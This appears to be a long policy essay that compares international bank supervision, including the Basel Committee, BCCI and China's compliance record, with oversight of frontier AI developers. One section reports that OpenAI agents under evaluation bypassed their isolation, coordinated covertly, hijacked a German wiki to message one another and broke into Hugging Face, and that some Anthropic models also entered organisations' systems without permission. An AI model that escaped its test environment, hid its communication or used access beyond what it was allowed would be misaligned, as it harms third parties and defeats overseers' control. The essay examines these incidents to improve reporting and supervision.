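Governments already cooperate on testing. The American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. According to a later OpenAI update, summarised in BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. British testers worked weekly on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, using tools that the company did not give the public.

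This work is useful and faster than most bank supervision. But the institutes see only what a developer agrees to show them, and even a reliable test of a model reveals little about how the company runs its internal experiments.

The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September would have permanent, employee-level access. Anthropic cites bank supervision as a model, but Rosenbacke and colleagues identify three things its plan lacks: pay that doesn't come from the company, a known procedure for escalating concerns, and the power to stop the company from taking certain actions. They would pay the evaluators from a fund shared by the laboratories and let them halt any action on a short, published list, such as letting agents operate outside their test environment.

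| | Testing by institutes | Evaluators inside a company | The proposed college |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | What the developer agrees to | Like an employee's, by promise | Records that the home authority can demand by law |
| Timing | Mostly around products and releases | Continuous | Continuous |
| Telling other governments | By agreement | No duty yet | A duty of membership |
| Power to stop the developer | None | None yet | The home authority's; hosts only in their own markets |

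The arrangements would work best together. Evaluators could notice a problem, institutes could test how serious it was, and the home authority could order the company to act. But governments shouldn't treat the evaluators as a replacement for a supervisor. Bingham criticised the Bank of England for relying too heavily on BCCI's auditors, and wrote that supervision "is a duty which cannot be delegated", according to extracts in The Independent.

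### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had bypassed the restrictions meant to isolate them and had coordinated with one another, and no person directed the individual steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers had seen some unauthorised communication and internet access in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

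Outsiders learned about the attack haphazardly. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI said days later that its models were responsible, according to the broadcaster KQED. Hugging Face had told law enforcement. The National (2026) could not establish whether anyone had told the White House or the federal agencies responsible for cybersecurity.

| 2026 | What happened | What the college could have added |
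|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's engineers notice the first signs | A report to the home authority, if the rules cover unexplained signs |
| 26 June to 13 July | The period that outside investigators later examined, including the attack | Notice to all members within days of OpenAI recognising the problem |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | An urgent request to developers to check whether their agents were responsible |
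| Days later | OpenAI says its models were responsible | Little, if the earlier steps had worked |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | A fuller account, including what OpenAI had withheld from the public |

The result depends mostly on what a developer has to report. If developers had to report only serious harm, the college would have heard nothing in May. If they had to report any unexplained contact between a test and the outside world, the home authority would have heard more than three weeks before 26 June. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* suggests that the extra time might have helped prevent the breach.

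A broad rule would also produce many false alarms. If developers reported 500 such signs a year and one preceded a serious attack, the home authority would need enough skilled staff to identify it. OpenAI's own engineers failed to recognize such a sign, and an outside authority might have failed too, but it would have had less reason than OpenAI to keep the evaluations running while it investigated.

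Only OpenAI could have stopped the agents at their source. CAISI and the British and Japanese institutes had no power to order it to do so, and the AI Office's enforcement powers did not begin until August. In the proposed college, the American authority could have suspended the evaluations until OpenAI proved they were isolated, and the host authorities could have warned companies in their own countries. A warning to Hugging Face might have mattered most, although nobody in May could have known that it would be the target.

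An American authority might also delay telling its foreign counterparts about a problem at a leading American developer, much as the Bank of England kept information from the Federal Reserve while it tried to save BCCI. The developer should therefore report to every member of the college at the same time.

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give federal officials emergency authority to intervene and require developers of some powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) also gives the argument that heavy-handed rules that punish disclosure could leave governments knowing less. Confidential reporting to a supervisory college would reduce that risk.

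Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thinks the law should make companies publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. He has a good case, because bank supervisors keep information confidential partly to avoid causing a run, and AI developers have no depositors. Secrecy still makes sense while a security hole is open, but much of the record could be published once it is fixed. Publicity also did some good in July. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations and eventually found four cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems without permission.

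The college could also investigate with more authority than outsiders had. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, drew on six days at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI could redact their report, though they wrote that they had noted every redaction important to their conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR, the non-profit that ran the investigation, says that a full inquiry into the causes could take weeks or months and would need deep access. The think tank cep points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified ones.

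### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office has since begun to do some of what a home authority would do. In October it sent information requests to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and to Anthropic about unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month.

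It is disputed whether the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents covers these cases. After their first report, developers that follow the code of practice send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). But the duties apply once a model is on the EU market, and OpenAI says that an internal research model, which it never put on the market, was mainly responsible. Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption covers the tests, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

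The Commission could reply that OpenAI has said GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved in the attack. If that model was on sale in the EU at the time, its involvement might be enough to bring the incident under the Act. The Commission also holds that a model's life begins with its main training run, which supports checking it before release. That argument is weaker for a model that its developer never intends to sell.

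OpenAI did file an EU report on an earlier episode, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to message one another. The Commission would not say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so outsiders can't tell whether it arrived in time to be useful.

American law is no clearer. LawAI, a research institute, thought it "far from clear" that the attack on Hugging Face met the definitions in the incident-reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois. If the narrow reading of the AI Act is also right, a developer could run its most capable model internally without any authority having a clear right to be told. As with BCCI, no supervisor would be responsible for what happened in the place where it was actually run.

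## China in the Basel Committee

A supervisory college for OpenAI could start with the United States and its allies, but common standards for frontier AI would also have to cover China, which has most of the leading developers outside America. Chinese and American officials have served together on the Basel Committee since 2009, through a trade war and years of disputes over chips and Taiwan, and China has adopted most of the committee's standards.

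Ian Bremmer, founder of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, thinks AI governance could work like financial governance. According to GZERO Media, his media company, he argues that the United States, China and Europe cooperate in financial bodies despite their conflicts because global finance is too important to break. This precedent is encouraging only if China actually complied with the financial standards, and did so for reasons that also apply to AI.

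### From insolvent banks to membership

When the first Basel accord came out in 1988, China had hardly any banks in the Western sense. Its banks had mostly kept accounts for the state under the planned economy. According to Knaack's *An Unlikely Champion of Global Finance* (2017), the central bank had existed for only four years. A 1995 law introduced the 8% minimum capital ratio, but officials enforced it weakly and lax accounting let banks hide their bad loans. Local governments used bank branches to fund their own projects and had little reason to repay. The state had to put money into the biggest banks in 1998 and again in 2003. An adviser to China's bank regulator recalled in The Japan Times' *Chinese finance comes of age* (2011) that in 2002 none of the major banks met even the 1988 standard.

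In 2003 China created a separate regulator, the China Banking Regulatory Commission (CBRC), which made meeting the old Basel minimum one of its first priorities. The government moved bad loans off the big banks' books and sold some of their shares to investors. The four largest banks raised about $74 billion on the Shanghai and Hong Kong stock markets between 2005 and 2010. According to CBRC figures cited in *The political economy of post-crisis regulatory response* (Walter, 2014), banks that met the minimum held 0.6% of the banking system's assets in 2003, just over 80% in early 2008 and 99.9% at the end of that year. Much of this improvement was real, because the government and investors had put money into the banks, but the CBRC was also assessing its own performance.

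The Basel Committee invited China to join in March 2009. The financial crisis mattered more to this decision than those figures did, because it had persuaded the G20's leaders that they needed the large emerging economies. The forum that became the FSB announced the same week that it would invite China too, as Investment Executive reported. The timing was good for China, since several Western banks supervised by the Committee's founders had just failed, while Chinese banks had bought few American mortgage bonds. China also joined in time for the negotiations on Basel III, the first global banking standard that it helped to write.

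### China's grades

China has received the top overall grade in every review under RCAP, the programme in which Committee members check one another's rules:

| Published | Rules | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | Capital | Compliant overall, with two components largely compliant |
| June 2016 | Systemically important banks | Compliant |
| July 2017 | Short-term liquidity | Compliant |
| November 2019 | Stable funding | Compliant |
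| November 2019 | Large exposures | Compliant |

China's grade on capital rules was better than the United States' in 2014 and much better than the European Union's. The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2013) describes how China achieved it. Luigi Federico Signorini of the Bank of Italy led a team of six experts, who compared the rules with the Basel text and visited Beijing. During the review, China's banking regulator, the CBRC, corrected about 90 of the problems that it and the assessors had found. It published the corrections in four notices on 19 July 2013, the last day changes could count towards the grade.

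The CBRC could move this fast because Chinese law let it write binding rules without going back to a legislature, an advantage EU officials lacked. China's record therefore provides little evidence about whether peer review can overcome political resistance.

The CBRC left a few gaps. It had set a fixed risk weight for loans to Chinese banks. The weight was stricter than Basel's while China had a good credit rating, but would have become too lenient if rating agencies downgraded the country. The assessors lowered the grade for that component because they couldn't rule out a downgrade. They also found that China didn't make banks disclose enough detail about credit risk and securitisation.

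For the later reviews, the Committee again used officials from countries that had disputes with China. The Basel Committee's *Systemically important banks* (2016) announced simultaneous reviews of China, the EU, Japan, Switzerland and the United States, where the most important global banks had their headquarters. Open Risk Manual's *BCBS D373* reports that China's rules were compliant. The following year Adam Farkas, then head of the EU's banking regulator, led the liquidity review with two experts, one of them from the United States. The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel III LCR regulations* (2017) reports that they found no gaps. A month later the Trump administration opened the trade investigation that led to its tariffs on Chinese goods. The tariff war was well under way when the Basel Committee's *RCAP Argentina and China* (2019) announced two more top grades.

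China has not always implemented Basel standards quickly. *China, Turkey lead regulatory laggards on Basel III framework* reported that these two countries made the least progress of any members over 14 months during the pandemic. But China began applying the final part of Basel III in January 2024, a year late but a year before the EU. The next test will be the Basel Committee's review of China's leverage rules, which the Committee plans to publish together with its review of the American rules in the second quarter of 2027.

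### Why China exceeded the standards

The capital rules that China issued in 2012 were stricter than Basel III. Banks had to hold core capital, mainly shares and retained profits, equal to 7.5% of their risk-weighted assets, compared with 7% under Basel III. Both figures include a buffer for bad times. The minimum leverage ratio was 4% instead of 3%. The rules applied to all 511 commercial banks, although only a few did much business abroad. Most other countries that exceeded the standard were rich financial centres such as Switzerland and Singapore, so Knaack set out to explain why China, a much poorer country, had also done so.

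Part of his answer is that complying with Basel III cost China little. Chinese banks had just raised a lot of capital, and the government fixed interest rates so that they earned 2 to 2.5 percentage points more on loans than they paid on deposits, compared with an average of about 1.45 points elsewhere. By September 2012 they already met the full Basel III capital requirements, while many Western banks were asking for until the end of 2018 to do so.

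Some Chinese officials also wanted the rules for domestic reasons. Knaack builds on work by Victor Shih, a political scientist who describes a long struggle between technocrats, who care most about financial stability, and party generalists, who want local growth and the lending that pays for it. The generalists won in 2009, when the government responded to the global crisis with a stimulus of 4 trillion yuan, mostly through the banks. Bank loans grew by a third in one year, and many went to local governments' investment companies. Strict capital rules gave the technocrats a way to slow lending, since a bank needs more capital for each new loan. Because the rules were an international commitment that foreigners checked, they were harder for the generalists to undo.

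The banks had their own reasons. To expand abroad, they needed licences from foreign supervisors and cheap funding from foreign investors, and neither group had much confidence in Chinese accounts. Knaack's main example is the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), which tried to buy the American business of a Hong Kong bank. The Federal Reserve blocked the purchase in 2011 and allowed it in 2012.

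This example is weaker than it looks. The Federal Reserve gave its approval in May 2012, a month before China issued its new capital rules. It had to decide whether Chinese authorities supervised ICBC's business worldwide, a condition Congress set for foreign banks in 1991 because of BCCI. China's broader record of reform probably helped, but a core capital requirement of 7.5% instead of 7% can't have made much difference.

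Chinese regulators also wanted their foreign colleagues to take them seriously. One told Knaack that the rules had made them think, "Okay, the Chinese regulators really made a lot of progress." The Committee decides by consensus, and a newcomer with little international banking business had few other ways to gain influence. But Knaack interviewed only 12 regulators, who may have been inclined to stress their peers' approval.

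Walter adds a more strategic motive. Chinese officials blamed the global crisis on weak Western regulation and worried that the United States would not carry out Basel III. If China hesitated, Americans could use that as an excuse, much as they had cited China's lack of targets when they rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

Walter and Knaack disagree about China's deadline for full compliance. Knaack writes that it was the end of 2016, two years before the international deadline. Walter reports that China postponed it to the end of 2018 as the economy slowed. Walter appears to be right, since GlobalCapital's *Red tape roundup* describes the final timetable as a six-year transition from January 2013, which runs to the end of 2018. China still exceeded the standard, but it gave up most of its head start once strict rules threatened growth.

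### Mock compliance

In *Governing finance*, Walter found varying degrees of mock compliance in Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand after the Asian financial crisis. These countries adopted strict rules but let their banks ignore them. Real compliance would have been very expensive for local companies, many of which belonged to powerful families. In his later work, Walter finds the same pattern in China during the 1990s and thinks some of the stricter rules China has adopted since then may be partly for show.

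The easiest method is to hide bad loans. Suppose a bank has 1,000 million yuan of loans, all with a risk weight of 100%, and 110 million of capital. If a tenth of the loans are bad and the bank will lose half the money on them, its capital falls to 60 million and its capital ratio to 6.3%. If it admits that only 1% of the loans are bad, it can report 10.6%, so raising the minimum from 8% to 10% wouldn't make it any safer. From 2000, when many of their borrowers were in serious trouble, Indonesian banks reported average capital ratios of around 20%, well above those of American banks.

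Knaack thinks the suspicion about China rests on little evidence. He points out that peer reviews leave less room for cheating and that China has brought its accounting standards close to international ones. But an American regulator told him that everyone he knew viewed Chinese data with great scepticism. The RCAP reviews can't settle the matter, because in 2013 the assessors used the CBRC's English translations, checked only a few of them against the Chinese, and relied on the CBRC for data about 12 banks. They did not judge whether banks classified their loans correctly or whether the CBRC supervised them well.

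### Shadow banking

Banks could also move the risk to where the rules didn't apply. If a Chinese bank lent 100 million yuan to a property developer, it needed roughly 10 million yuan of capital. It could instead sell savers a wealth management product, which paid more than a deposit, and pass the money to a trust company that made the loan. The bank then often needed no capital for the loan. Many savers assumed the bank would repay them if the developer didn't, and a bank that cared about its reputation might feel it had to.

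This is part of shadow banking, which is lending outside the ordinary rules for banks. According to central bank figures cited by Knaack, shadow banking made up 30% of the 17.3 trillion yuan of new credit in 2013, up from 23% the year before. Strict capital rules may have made the problem worse by giving banks more reason to avoid them.

The assessors knew about these products in 2013 but left them out of their review of the securitisation rules, because the CBRC told them that the products did not divide credit risk into layers and that banks had not promised to lend to them in an emergency. That was a reasonable reading of the Basel text, but it excluded the fastest-growing danger in Chinese finance from a review that ended in a top grade. Chinese regulators did much more about it in 2018, when they told financial firms to stop guaranteeing returns on such products, and the sector shrank.

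### Baoshang Bank

On 24 May 2019 the authorities seized Baoshang Bank, a lender in Inner Mongolia, in China's first bank takeover for about twenty years. Tomorrow Holdings, a private conglomerate, owned 89% of the bank's shares. A central bank official later wrote that Tomorrow had used 209 shell companies to borrow about 156 billion yuan from Baoshang, and that all the loans had gone bad. In its last annual accounts, for 2016, the bank had reported that less than 2% of its loans were bad.

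The Basel standard on large exposures generally limits what a bank may lend to one group of connected borrowers to 25% of its Tier 1 capital. A bank with 40 billion yuan in Tier 1 capital could lend a single group up to 10 billion. China had its own limits on loans to a bank's owners long before it adopted this standard. Less than six months after the takeover, the Committee correctly graded China compliant on large exposures, because China's rules matched the text of the standard.

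Unlike Silicon Valley Bank, which regulators had exempted, Baoshang evaded rules that applied to it. Comparing China's rules with the Basel standards would not have revealed Tomorrow Group's shell companies. Local supervisors should have found them, and prosecutors later charged a former head of the regulator's Inner Mongolia office with taking bribes.

Baoshang held only about 0.2% of the banking system's assets, so its failure doesn't prove that China's compliance as a whole was a sham. Two other regional banks needed rescues that year, while the biggest banks stayed sound. Mock compliance was probably most common among smaller banks with powerful local owners. The big banks had foreign shareholders and outside auditors, and they wanted licences in New York and London.

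### China's influence on the rules

Knaack argues that China was a rule-taker on bank capital because it had little cross-border banking and its regulators had less experience than their Western colleagues. By 2013 ICBC had more Tier 1 capital than any other bank in the world, but in 2017 Chinese banks still had only about 4% of their assets abroad. No Chinese official has chaired the Committee. Some scholars had expected China to resist Western standards or try to rewrite them once it joined. Drezner, for example, predicted in 2010 that China and the West would either promote rival standards or agree on ones that nobody enforced, but neither happened on bank capital.

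China won more time to comply when a standard would have been expensive. In November 2015 the FSB agreed how much loss-absorbing funding the most important global banks must have. This funding includes capital and certain long-term bonds whose holders take losses if the bank fails. The minimum was 16% of risk-weighted assets from 2019 and 18% from 2022. Banks from emerging economies had until 2025 and 2028 to meet these levels, although the deadlines could come sooner if their country's bond market grew quickly. Only four banks qualified for the delay, all of them Chinese.

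These banks had plenty of capital but relied mostly on deposits and had issued few suitable bonds. For a bank with 10 trillion yuan of risk-weighted assets, the 16% minimum meant 1.6 trillion yuan of loss-absorbing funding. The concession supports Knaack's point about costs, since China exceeded the capital standard, which it could easily meet, but asked for six more years to meet the harder 16% minimum. An earlier FSB draft would have exempted the four banks altogether, so the outcome was a compromise.

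China also contested how the FSB described shadow banking. *From shadow banking to digital financial inclusion* (Knaack and Gruin, 2018) covers this dispute. Chinese scholars and officials argued that the international proposals didn't suit Chinese conditions. They preferred to talk about digital financial inclusion, which means bringing payments and loans to people whom banks had neglected, often through mobile phones. The G20 adopted principles on digital financial inclusion in 2016, when China held the presidency.

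### Russia after 2022

China joined the Committee alongside Russia, whose case shows what can happen to a member in a much worse conflict. After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Western governments froze around $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and cut several of its banks off from the main international payment-messaging network. On 10 March the BIS suspended the Russian central bank's access to all BIS services and meetings, which also kept Russia out of the Basel Committee's work.

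The Basel Committee never formally expelled Russia, but it has not updated its record of Russian rules since September 2021. It reviewed Russia's capital and liquidity rules in 2016 but never published a review of its rules on stable funding or large exposures. The Committee says on its website that it has reviewed all members' rules in both of these areas, which is true only if it no longer counts Russia as a member.

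The loose structure of the Basel bodies proved useful because the BIS could shut Russia out two weeks after the invasion and can readmit it without renegotiating a treaty. The other members carried on as before, including China, which opposed the sanctions but kept its seat and issued its final Basel III rules the following year. The Financial Action Task Force went further and suspended Russia's membership in February 2023.

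The Committee survived a war, but without Russia, one of the two sides. It could manage without Russia because Russian banks did little business abroad and sanctions had already cut many of them off. Losing China would be far more serious, since it has the world's largest banking system. An AI committee could depend on China this heavily from the start. If a crisis over Taiwan led the United States and its allies to exclude China, the remaining members could still agree on standards. But the committee would lose its only means of checking their main competitor, just when each side had the most reason to race.

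### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Bank capital rules have almost no military drawback for China. An army is no weaker because the country's banks have a core capital ratio of 7.5% instead of 7%. For AI, the military drawback depends on the rule. Neither government gives up a useful weapon by testing whether a model would help an amateur make a pathogen, and both gain from protecting model weights against criminals. A rule that delayed the most capable models would have a much greater military drawback, because both governments expect those models to matter in war.

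Cyber abilities are the hardest case because intelligence agencies want the same skills that make a model dangerous in a criminal's hands, and a government that shared its test results might reveal what its own hackers can do. Rivals can still agree on some military uses. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, though they didn't agree on any way to check this.

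The Basel standards also served China's own interests. Bad loans threatened Chinese savers and the Communist Party's hold on the economy, so reformers would have wanted stricter rules even without foreign pressure. Much of this reasoning also applies to AI. Criminals could use a powerful model to attack Chinese hospitals, and the party has good reason to fear AI systems it can't control because it places such weight on staying in charge.

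It is less clear which officials would act as the reformers in AI. The CBRC's main task was to keep banks solvent. China's internet regulator has broad powers over AI services but has used them largely to police content. The government, meanwhile, is pushing for rapid adoption, and its August 2025 plan aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027. International standards could help officials who want more safety testing argue against those who want growth, as Basel helped the banking reformers. Standards from a US-led body would probably weaken their case, because opponents could call the standards an attempt to hold China back.

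Reliance on a government's own data is the part of the Basel model least suited to AI. The Committee could accept the CBRC's figures partly because investors and auditors also examined the big banks, and because Chinese savers and taxpayers would bear most of the losses if the figures were false. If a government hid a dangerous AI model, people in other countries could suffer as much as its own citizens, and its country might gain a military lead. RCAP assessors learned little about Baoshang, and a foreign team that checked only the text of Chinese AI law would learn just as little about a secret training run.

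Published weights partly solve this problem, because anyone can download and test the model. In September 2025 the American testing centre CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models without needing China's permission. But this works only for models whose weights are published. The leading American developers keep the weights of their best models private, so Chinese testers can't examine them in the same way.

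China would also have less to gain from complying with AI standards than with Basel's. Chinese banks that followed Basel could hope for licences and cheaper funding abroad, but passing a safety review would not get Chinese developers the advanced chips that the United States withholds.

Under these conditions, a first agreement would be most likely to succeed if it covered pathogen tests, the security of model weights and warnings about accidents. Limits on model capabilities would need much stronger checks than the Basel Committee has ever had.

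### The talks of 2026

For most of 2026, governments did not move towards even the easier kind of agreement. In February Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." By July the think tank Brookings was preparing participants in an international dialogue with a briefing called *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Hassabis had asked for an American-led standards body at one of the summer's meetings, the June summit of the G7, which does not include China.

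In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the government offered Shanghai as its headquarters. Xi Jinping promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders that November. The plan emphasizes giving poorer countries access to AI, which may win it support among governments that the G7 leaves out. When China joined the Basel Committee, other countries had run it for 34 years, and China mostly accepted their rules. China now has leading AI developers, and there is no established AI committee for it to join, so it has much less reason to start by accepting rules written by others.

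Canada made a more modest attempt to bridge the gap. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018, and it gave Chinese banks their later deadline during his tenure. He met Xi on 17 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) reports that, by Canada's account, they agreed to strengthen cooperation on AI governance but named no body to do the work and set no timetable. The next day, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Carney called the lack of global governance "an enormous risk".

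He suggested that countries begin by developing ways to monitor AI and sharing what they learn from incidents. Sharing lessons is a sensible place to start because it gives away little military advantage if governments leave out the details of an attack. A Chinese laboratory that runs its own agents could benefit from knowing how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July, whatever it thinks of American policy. Monitoring would be harder because each government would have to decide how much of its developers' work to let others see.

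Canada and China can't settle this on their own, because most of the leading developers are American. Britain plans to make AI central to its 2027 G20 presidency and to seek shared principles and standards. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and its leaders' call for wider membership in 2008, two months after Lehman Brothers collapsed, helped bring China into the Basel Committee.

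## Systemic risk in banking and in frontier AI

The collapse of Lehman Brothers helped bring China into the Basel Committee and also changed the aims of bank regulators. Before 2008 they focused mostly on the safety of individual banks, but afterwards they also considered the safety of the whole system, an approach they call macroprudential. Borio (2010), in *Implementing a macroprudential framework*, traces the word to meetings at the BIS in the late 1970s, but hardly anyone outside the field knew it before the crisis. Some people now want to regulate AI in the same way, and the EU's AI law uses the term "systemic risk", though with a rather different meaning.

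### How a whole system fails

Systemic risk is usually defined as the risk of a disruption to financial services that starts with damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously hurt the rest of the economy. This definition comes from the IMF, BIS and FSB's *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). Under it, a fall in share prices counts if it weakens banks so much that they stop lending, but not if it only makes people poorer.

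Suppose ten banks each have 100 million of assets and 5 million of capital. If one fails and can't repay 6 million that it borrowed from another, its lender fails too and may bring down a third bank, a process called contagion. Suppose instead that no bank owes another anything, but each has lent 20 million to property developers. If those loans lose 30% of their value, each bank loses 6 million and all ten fail together, because they had a common exposure. *Systemic Risk and the Financial System*, a textbook chapter, calls contagion the domino model and common exposure the tsunami model.

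Common exposures tend to build up in good times. When property prices rise, few borrowers default, so lending against property looks safe and banks do more of it, which pushes prices up further. Borio calls it a paradox that the system looks strongest when it is most vulnerable. A supervisor who examined the ten banks one at a time during the boom would find each of them healthy.

Many small banks with similar loans can do as much damage as one very large bank. Borio points out that in the American banking crisis of the 1930s, the turmoil did not come from the largest institutions.

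### Basel II and the crisis

Critics of the Committee argue that Basel II helped cause the crisis of 2007–09. It let large banks set much of their own capital requirement with models that produced lower figures when recent losses were low. It also relied on credit ratings, which proved far too generous for mortgage bonds, and it didn't limit total borrowing.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision acknowledges in its *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* (2022) that Basel II lacked measures against excessive leverage. Some of the capital classed as highest quality also could not absorb losses while a bank was still operating. When the losses came, heavily indebted banks had to sell assets cheaply, which pushed down prices and hurt other banks that held the same assets.

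Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, is a good example for the critics. In June 2007 its supervisor approved its Basel II models. The bank then decided it had more capital than it needed, and in July it announced a 30% increase in its interim dividend. In September its depositors were queuing to withdraw their money. The dividend didn't cause the run, which began after the bank lost its funding from financial markets. But Basel II had no rule about that funding either.

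The best defence of Basel II is that it took effect too late to be the main cause of the financial crisis. Banks made most of the bad American mortgage loans before 2007, when American commercial banks were still under Basel I, and European banks adopted Basel II only in 2007 and 2008. The older rules already gave banks a reason to turn loans into bonds. Under the American version, $100 million of mortgages required $4 million of capital, but $100 million of top-rated bonds backed by similar mortgages required only $1.6 million.

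This defence has limits. For banks with approved models, Basel II could cut the requirement on such bonds to about $560,000, so it would have strengthened the same bad incentive. The large American investment banks were also using a version of Basel II before the crisis, with their regulator's permission. One of them, Bear Stearns, had a reported capital ratio above 10% shortly before it collapsed in March 2008.

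Basel II probably didn't cause the 2008 financial crisis, but it was making the rules worse. It also shows how a common standard can create a common exposure. If the standard underestimates an asset's risk, banks in every country have a reason to buy it. An AI standard could do something similar if every developer used the same tests and those tests missed a danger.

### The macroprudential tools

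Each November the FSB publishes a list of global systemically important banks. The Basel Committee's method scores banks on their size, their links to other institutions, how easily others could replace their services, their complexity and their cross-border business. The scores sort banks into five groups, with a capital surcharge that rises from 1% of risk-weighted assets in the lowest group to 3.5% in the highest. According to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), the latest list has 29 banks. Sixteen are in the lowest group, JPMorgan Chase is alone in the fourth, where the surcharge is 2.5%, and the fifth is empty. For a bank with $2 trillion of risk-weighted assets, a 2.5% surcharge is $50 billion.

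The countercyclical buffer lets national authorities make banks hold additional capital, up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, when lending grows too fast. Authorities can release the buffer in a downturn so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. The Basel Committee's guide for setting it is the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far private debt, as a share of national income, has risen above its long-run trend. The suggested buffer starts when the gap passes 2 percentage points and reaches its maximum at 10, so a gap of 6 points would suggest a buffer of 1.25%. Authorities can set a different figure but must explain why.

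In a stress test, supervisors assume a severe recession, with a given rise in unemployment and fall in house prices, and estimate how much capital each bank would have left. Borio warns that such tests falsely reassured policymakers before 2008, because the models could not produce enough damage when they started from the conditions of the time.

The largest banks must have resolution plans for their own failure and hold enough loss-absorbing funding to make those plans work. According to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), senior officials in each bank's crisis management group regularly review whether authorities could wind up the bank in practice. Swiss authorities had such a plan for Credit Suisse but chose not to use it.

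### Whether the tools worked

The Basel Committee's December 2022 evaluation is the most thorough assessment of Basel III's effects, although it was judging its own work. It covers the parts of Basel III that countries had implemented by 2019. Between 2011 and 2021, banks' average ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets rose from around 7% to around 13%. Most of the increase came from banks holding more capital rather than from lower estimates of risk.

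Banks might have raised capital after the crisis even without the rules, so the evaluators compared banks that the rules affected more and less. A bank whose capital ratio was one percentage point lower than another's when its country announced the rules raised it by about 0.18 points more over the next five years. In Japan, only internationally active banks had to follow Basel III, and they improved more than the others. This is fairly good evidence that the rules made individual banks stronger. The evaluators found no sign that the rules had reduced the total supply of credit.

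The evidence on systemic risk is weaker. The evaluators used share prices to estimate measures such as how much the financial system's potential losses grow when a particular bank is in trouble. Three of their four measures fell by roughly 45% to 55% after countries announced the capital rules. But the effect was no longer statistically significant once the evaluators accounted for other changes in each period. Most countries announced the reforms at about the same time, so the effect of Basel III is hard to separate from the effects of other events in those years.

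Borio warned in 2010 that measures based on market prices make systemic risk look low during a boom, when it is building up. Most of the Committee's data come from the calm years up to 2019, so some of the improvement may reflect investors' confidence rather than safety.

The pandemic was a better test, and banks came through it well, but with huge government support. BIS's *Evaluation of implemented Basel III standards* says that temporary cuts in capital requirements seem to have supported lending, but that their effect is difficult to separate from that of the government support. Banks can clearly absorb larger losses than in 2008. The system as a whole is probably safer too, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

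### Systemic risk in AI

Under the EU's AI Act, a risk is systemic if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products built on those models. The impact can come from a model's reach or from harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The code of practice lists four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

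A risk can meet this definition without any failure spreading from one institution to another. Under the Act, systemic risk depends on what a model can do, whereas financial regulators focus on how institutions affect one another. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that the Act is too narrow. On this reading, a danger that older models pose to about the same degree isn't systemic under the Act, however serious it is. A model could also lose its systemic label because a competitor released a better one, even though it was no less dangerous than before.

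Some AI risks fit the financial definition of systemic risk. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) examines what happens when many AI agents in finance use the same underlying model. Each firm can check its own agent carefully and still be in danger, because all the agents may make the same mistake at the same time. The shared model is a common exposure, much like property loans held by ten different banks.

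A third meaning, common in debates about AI safety, is a catastrophe that a single model causes or makes possible. The three meanings overlap only partly:

| Case | Financial definition | AI Act | Catastrophe from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty banks' agents share a model and all sell the same assets at once | Yes, if lending or payments break down | Only if the risk is specific to the most advanced models | No |
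| A frontier model helps a novice make a pathogen that causes a pandemic | Only if financial services break down too | Yes | Yes |
| An older model wrongly rejects job applicants at thousands of companies | No | Probably not | No |

Hacker and his co-authors would count large-scale discrimination, as in the last case, as systemic.

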